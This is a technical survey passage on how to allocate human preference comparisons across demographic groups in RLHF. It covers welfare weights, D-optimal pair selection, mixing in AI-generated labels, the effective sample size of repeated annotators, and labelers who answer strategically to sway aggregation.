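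Welfare weights can matter more than the coefficients. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and equal coefficients, the minority gets 18.8% of the budget if widths add up and 10% if errors are independent. Under the egalitarian rule, which has no weights, it gets half. Proportional sampling is therefore optimal only when errors are independent, coefficients are equal and each group's welfare weight is its population share.

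A developer who already has some data should ask where the next comparison would help most. In the running example, a fifth minority comparison of B with the reference lowers the minority's width for B by 0.053. One more majority comparison lowers the majority's width by 0.00005, about a thousandth as much.

Slack also changes the egalitarian split, because only the part of a group's width that exceeds its slack counts. With equal coefficients and a budget of 1,000, a slack of 0.05 cuts a group's share from half to about 14%. A developer would need to be confident about the slack before relying on it.

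### Choosing which pairs to label

All these formulas take $C_m$ as given, but it depends on which pairs the group compares. The next table keeps the minority's number of comparisons at 100 and changes only the pairs.

| Minority's 100 comparisons | Width for A | Width for B | Width for the difference between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 of A and 4 of B with the reference | 0.102 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
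| 50 of each with the reference | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.2 |
| A third each: A with the reference, B with the reference, A with B | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| All of B with the reference | unlimited | 0.1 | unlimited |

With the original mix, the minority would need 1,250 comparisons to narrow its interval for B to a width of 0.141. Comparing A directly with B gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their rewards without widening the interval for either. These comparisons also supply the data that the pairwise method from an earlier section lacked.

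The three-way split is the D-optimal design for this problem, meaning that it maximizes the determinant of the information matrix and so minimizes the volume of the confidence set. In the linear approximation, the information matrix is $\Sigma_m$, and a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that the D-optimal design gives every available feature difference a coverage coefficient of at most $\sqrt d$. For 4,096 features that limit is 64, so 500 comparisons guarantee a width of at most 2.9. For a known shared space of dimension 8, they guarantee a width of at most 0.13. A small group can therefore cover every direction adequately only if the number of dimensions is small.

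The exact information matrix also depends on how predictable each answer is. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it to choose both the pair and the annotator. Their model gives all annotators the same reward weights $\theta$ but lets each annotator $j$ have a rationality $\beta_j$, which may vary with the subject of the prompt. An answer about a pair with feature difference $z$ contributes

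$$\beta_j^2\,p(1-p)\,zz^\top,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_j\,\theta\cdot z}}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the two responses are equally good. For an annotator with rationality 1, a pair whose rewards differ by 3 provides less than a fifth as much information as a pair with equal rewards.

Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational annotator is not always the most informative. If two responses differ in reward by 1, the factor $\beta^2p(1-p)$ is 0.20 at rationality $\beta=1$, 0.42 at $\beta=2$ and 0.17 at $\beta=5$, where the annotator almost always picks the better response.

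Their algorithm starts with a small, varied sample, then repeatedly adds the pair and annotator that most increase the determinant, collects the answer and refits the weights. A batch version adds the best $K$ combinations at once. As the budget grows, the design approaches the D-optimal one, and its determinant is at least as large as when the algorithm selects only pairs or only annotators. Pessimism is still necessary. In one of their simulations, the loss of the learner without pessimism stayed constant even though the reward estimates kept improving.

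This method is risky for small groups because it assumes shared weights. Fitted to the running example, it would model the minority as a less rational version of the majority, with a rationality of about 0.40. A majority comparison of B would then appear almost six times as informative as a minority one, and the algorithm would collect its comparisons from the majority. A developer can avoid this by setting each group's share of the comparisons first and then running the selection separately within each group.

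D-optimal designs also spend comparisons on directions that the final policy may not use. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, weight each direction by its effect on the policy. They study DPO with a KL penalty and one source of preferences. For a sampling design $D$ and $n$ comparisons, they prove upper and lower bounds on the loss that are both proportional to

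$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I(\theta^*)\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}(\theta^*)\big).$$

Here $\Sigma_D$ is the covariance of the compared pairs' feature differences, the dagger marks a pseudoinverse, and $I(\theta^*)$ measures how much the best policy's response probabilities change when the weights move in each direction.

Han and colleagues generate a larger pool of responses and label only the most informative pairs, whereas *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) describes the common practice as labeling two randomly chosen responses. In their simulations, the design clearly beat both random pairs and pairs drawn according to the model's own probabilities. It also beat arbitrary selection with 175 labels on a movie-review task and with 80,400 or more on Anthropic's dialogue data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its method improves less on D-optimal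 design than on selective sampling, another way of choosing queries, so D-optimal design is already a strong baseline.

None of these methods helps if the pool of candidates lacks the kind of response that a small group prefers.

### When the target policy is unknown

A developer can compute a group's covariance matrix before anyone answers, but $C_m$ also depends on the target policy, which the answers are supposed to reveal.

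Han and colleagues face the same circularity, since their criterion contains the unknown $\theta^*$. They substitute the reference policy's weights and prove that the resulting design is within a constant factor of the best one, where the factor depends on how far the best policy is from the reference policy.

This substitution works badly for small groups if the reference policy rarely gives the responses they want. Suppose the policy chooses A half of the time, B one time in a thousand, and the reference response otherwise. If the design may compare A and B only with the reference response, the criterion assigns about 6% of the comparisons to B. That is far more than the 0.3% that would include B if the developer sampled pairs from the policy, but it is close to the minority's 4% in the running example. Under a strong KL penalty, 6% is reasonable because the trained model will hardly use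 B anyway. It is too little for a developer who wants the best response for the minority.

A pilot sample avoids this dependence on the reference policy. The developer lists policies that could plausibly be the target, including some that give responses the current model rarely writes. In the first stage, every group makes the same number of comparisons, with pairs chosen to cover all the listed policies well. The developer then computes the lowest and highest plausible welfare of each policy and drops any whose highest value is below another's lowest. In the second stage, the developer uses the rest of the budget on the remaining policies, with each group's largest coefficient among them in the allocation formula.

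In the running example, a pilot of 100 comparisons per group, split evenly over the three pairs, gives every reward a width of 0.141. If the estimates equal the true rewards, A's egalitarian welfare is at most 0.491 and B's is at least 0.559, so the developer can drop A. All further comparisons can then be between B and the reference, which makes each one twice as useful for estimating B.

Proper 95% intervals are about four times as wide as these illustrative ones. Dropping A would then take roughly 1,000 comparisons per group, so with a total budget of 1,000 the second stage would still have to cover both responses. A pilot therefore rules out only clearly inferior policies. If each of the $k$ unrelated responses that remain needs its own comparisons with the reference, covering all of them takes $k$ times as many comparisons as covering one.

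The coefficients need not be precise. If the developer estimates the minority's coefficient as 2 when it is 3, the egalitarian split becomes 200 to 800, and the largest width rises only from 0.100 to 0.106.

Because the pilot's answers influence which pairs people judge later, confidence sets that treat the pairs as fixed in advance may no longer be valid. Liu and colleagues prove that a version with a larger radius is valid for adaptively chosen pairs. In the squared radius, $d$ becomes $d$ times a logarithm of the sample size.

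### Borrowing from multi-distribution learning

Theory on sampling from several populations suggests that learning from them together could take far less data than learning from each separately. In multi-distribution learning, a learner can draw labeled examples from any of $k$ distributions and must output one predictor whose worst error over all of them is nearly as small as possible. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) achieves this with about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed excess error and $d$ measures the complexity of the predictor class. Learning each distribution separately takes about $dk/\varepsilon^2$, which is nearly 24 times as many for 4,096 dimensions and 24 groups. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reaches almost the same rate and concludes that learning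 from many distributions needs hardly more data than learning from one.

The reduction in sample size comes from requiring one predictor to serve every group. If two groups give opposite answers about the same pair, the single predictor with the lowest worst-group error is a coin flip, so a learner can meet its guarantee without learning what each group prefers, which a welfare rule needs to know. The predictor could take the group's label as an input, but a class with separate linear rewards for each of $k$ groups has dimension $dk$, which cancels the reduction unless something like a shared representation ties the groups' preferences together.

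The sampling strategy is easier to transfer. Over several rounds, these algorithms draw more data from the distributions where the current predictor does worst, much as the egalitarian formula sends comparisons to the group with the largest width. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows that when some predictor fits all $k$ distributions perfectly, the best algorithm with $r$ rounds needs roughly $dk^{\Theta(1/r)}/\varepsilon$ examples. With two rounds, that number still grows like a power of $k$, the number of groups. This result is for a single shared predictor, so it doesn't give the number of comparisons needed for a two-stage plan with separate rewards.

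### Adding AI-generated labels

A developer can also have people label some comparisons and let a language model guess the remaining answers from a description of each person. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study how to allocate the human labels. They define a person's supervision utility as 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that the training data contains for that person, with human labels counting as error-free. Their method, WAPA, repeatedly requests the human label that adds most to a welfare function of these utilities. The gain from a label is roughly

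$$\frac{s}{M}\times w_i\times(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}.$$

Here $s$ is the estimated error of the AI label, $M$ is now the number of prompts, $w_i$ is a priority weight, $U_i$ is person $i$'s current utility and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. At $\rho=1$ the method maximizes average utility. At $\rho=-5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, which Ding and colleagues use in one experiment, the same improvement counts 2.5 times as much for someone with a utility of 0.7 as for someone with 0.9. They prove that if the best max-min allocation is unique, a sufficiently negative $\rho$ selects it regardless of the weights, which parallels the egalitarian formula above. They also prove that maximizing average utility can leave a group far below a minimum even when the budget could have met that minimum.

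In the experiments, human labels covered 20% of the comparisons, and a designated tenth of the people had double weight. Training on the mixed labels closed 75–86% of the average gap between policies trained only on AI labels and policies trained only on true labels. However, the "human" labels came from existing datasets, and the preferences in the policy experiments were synthetic.

WAPA uses three other language models to estimate the error of each AI label. Suppose a person prefers the first of two responses with probability 0.2, but the labeling model and the other models all predict 0.9. The estimated error is then 0.09, while the true expected error is 0.65. WAPA would rank this comparison far below one where the labeling model predicts 0.5, whose estimated error is 0.25. Shared errors like this are most likely for groups about which the models have little information. A random pilot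 of human answers from each group would expose them by measuring the error directly.

### Many answers from few people

Small groups are hard to recruit from, so developers may be tempted to ask a few members many questions. Answers from one person resemble each other, because that person may like a response more or less than the group does on average. If $q$ people give $b$ answers each about the same reward, and two answers by the same person have correlation $c$, the answers are worth

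$$\frac{qb}{1+(b-1)\,c}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 answers from 5 people are worth about 34. The same number from 20 people are worth 71. However many questions the 5 people answer, the total never exceeds $5/0.1=50$.

At this correlation, the estimated 560 comparisons by PRISM's 31 Muslim participants would be worth about 207 independent comparisons, and the count-based width would rise from 0.042 to 0.070. The correlation in PRISM could be higher or lower. A developer can estimate the correlation from the pilot if several people answer the same questions.

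Recruiting a person costs more than asking one more question. If it costs ten times as much, a fixed budget gives the most information when each person answers $\sqrt{10(1-c)/c}$ questions, where $c$ is the correlation between answers from the same person. This is 9 to 10 questions when $c = 0.1$. Asking each person 67 questions, the median in Community Alignment, would give less than half as much information about a group's average for the same money, but it may still be worthwhile if the aim is to model individuals.

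*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends following survey practice by defining the target population, setting quotas for its subgroups, recruiting through several channels and recording who the annotators are. Developers can then reweight the answers to match the population, but this reduces the effective sample size. If people who make up half of a group supply only 20% of its answers, reweighting gives 100 answers an effective sample size of 64.

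Some answers also reveal little about anyone's preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that inconsistent answers in two datasets were biased in a particular direction rather than just noisy. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In a group with five annotators, removing one loses a fifth of the people who represent it. The developer could repeat a few questions in the pilot to see how inconsistent the answers are before choosing an exclusion rule.

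### People who answer strategically

Zhong and colleagues assume that people answer honestly, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that pessimistic welfare maximization can reward false answers. In their example, one labeler values only the first of two features and another values only the second. A compromise response has the features (1/2, 1/2), and a lopsided response has (3/4, 0). If both labelers are honest, the compromise gives each of them 0.5 and has the higher average. If the first labeler answers as though the second feature were harmful, with weights (1, −1), the compromise's apparent average falls to 0.25, and the method picks the lopsided response, whose average is 0.375. The first labeler then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. A similar lie also works against the max-min objective of MaxMin-RLHF.

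The proof assumes enough data for perfect estimates, so it doesn't establish whether labelers benefit more from lying when samples are small. The illustrative widths give a partial answer: a small sample alone changes little, because a labeler's answers don't affect the pessimistic penalty. If each labeler makes 100 comparisons, 50 isolating each feature, the penalties for the two responses are almost equal, and the first labeler has to claim a weight below about −0.52 on the second feature to change the outcome.

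When coverage is uneven, a smaller lie is enough to tilt the result. If only 4 of the first labeler's 100 comparisons concern the second feature, the penalty falls mainly on the compromise, and a claimed weight of −0.16 is enough. If only 2 do, the learner picks the lopsided response even when both labelers are honest. A group that writes its own prompts could therefore tilt the result by avoiding a subject, without giving any false answers. Assigning the pairs to each group prevents this.

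Kleine Buening and colleagues' own learner, which uses the median of the labelers' weights, limits the reward for lying. Under an assumption about which policies are available, labeler $i$ can gain at most a constant times

$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $k$ is the number of labelers, $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler, and $\kappa_i$ is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy in that labeler's data. Cutting a labeler's sample from 900 to 100 therefore triples the limit on the gain, although the actual gain may be smaller. Because $\kappa_i$ depends only on the assigned pairs, a D-optimal design, which already helps when the target is unknown, also tightens this limit.

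The median can harm minorities, however. Suppose six labelers have the majority's rewards from the running example and four have the minority's. The average reward is 0.68 for A and 0.70 for B, so B is the better choice, but the median is 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B, so the learner picks A. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that the gap between median and average shrinks as more labelers join, but their proof fails for skewed populations. With a 60–40 split, the gap for A approaches 0.22, not zero, as the number of labelers grows.

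No method avoids the problem entirely. A learner that never rewards lying provably achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) therefore treats the sampling strategy as part of the incentives that a developer designs, along with the aggregation rule. Splitting a budget by coverage coefficients for a fixed list of policies gives people no reason to lie, because their answers don't affect the coefficients. Splitting it by estimated slack gives them a reason to lie, because a group that understates its rewards in the pilot looks worse off, so the egalitarian rule gives it more comparisons and more influence over the policy.
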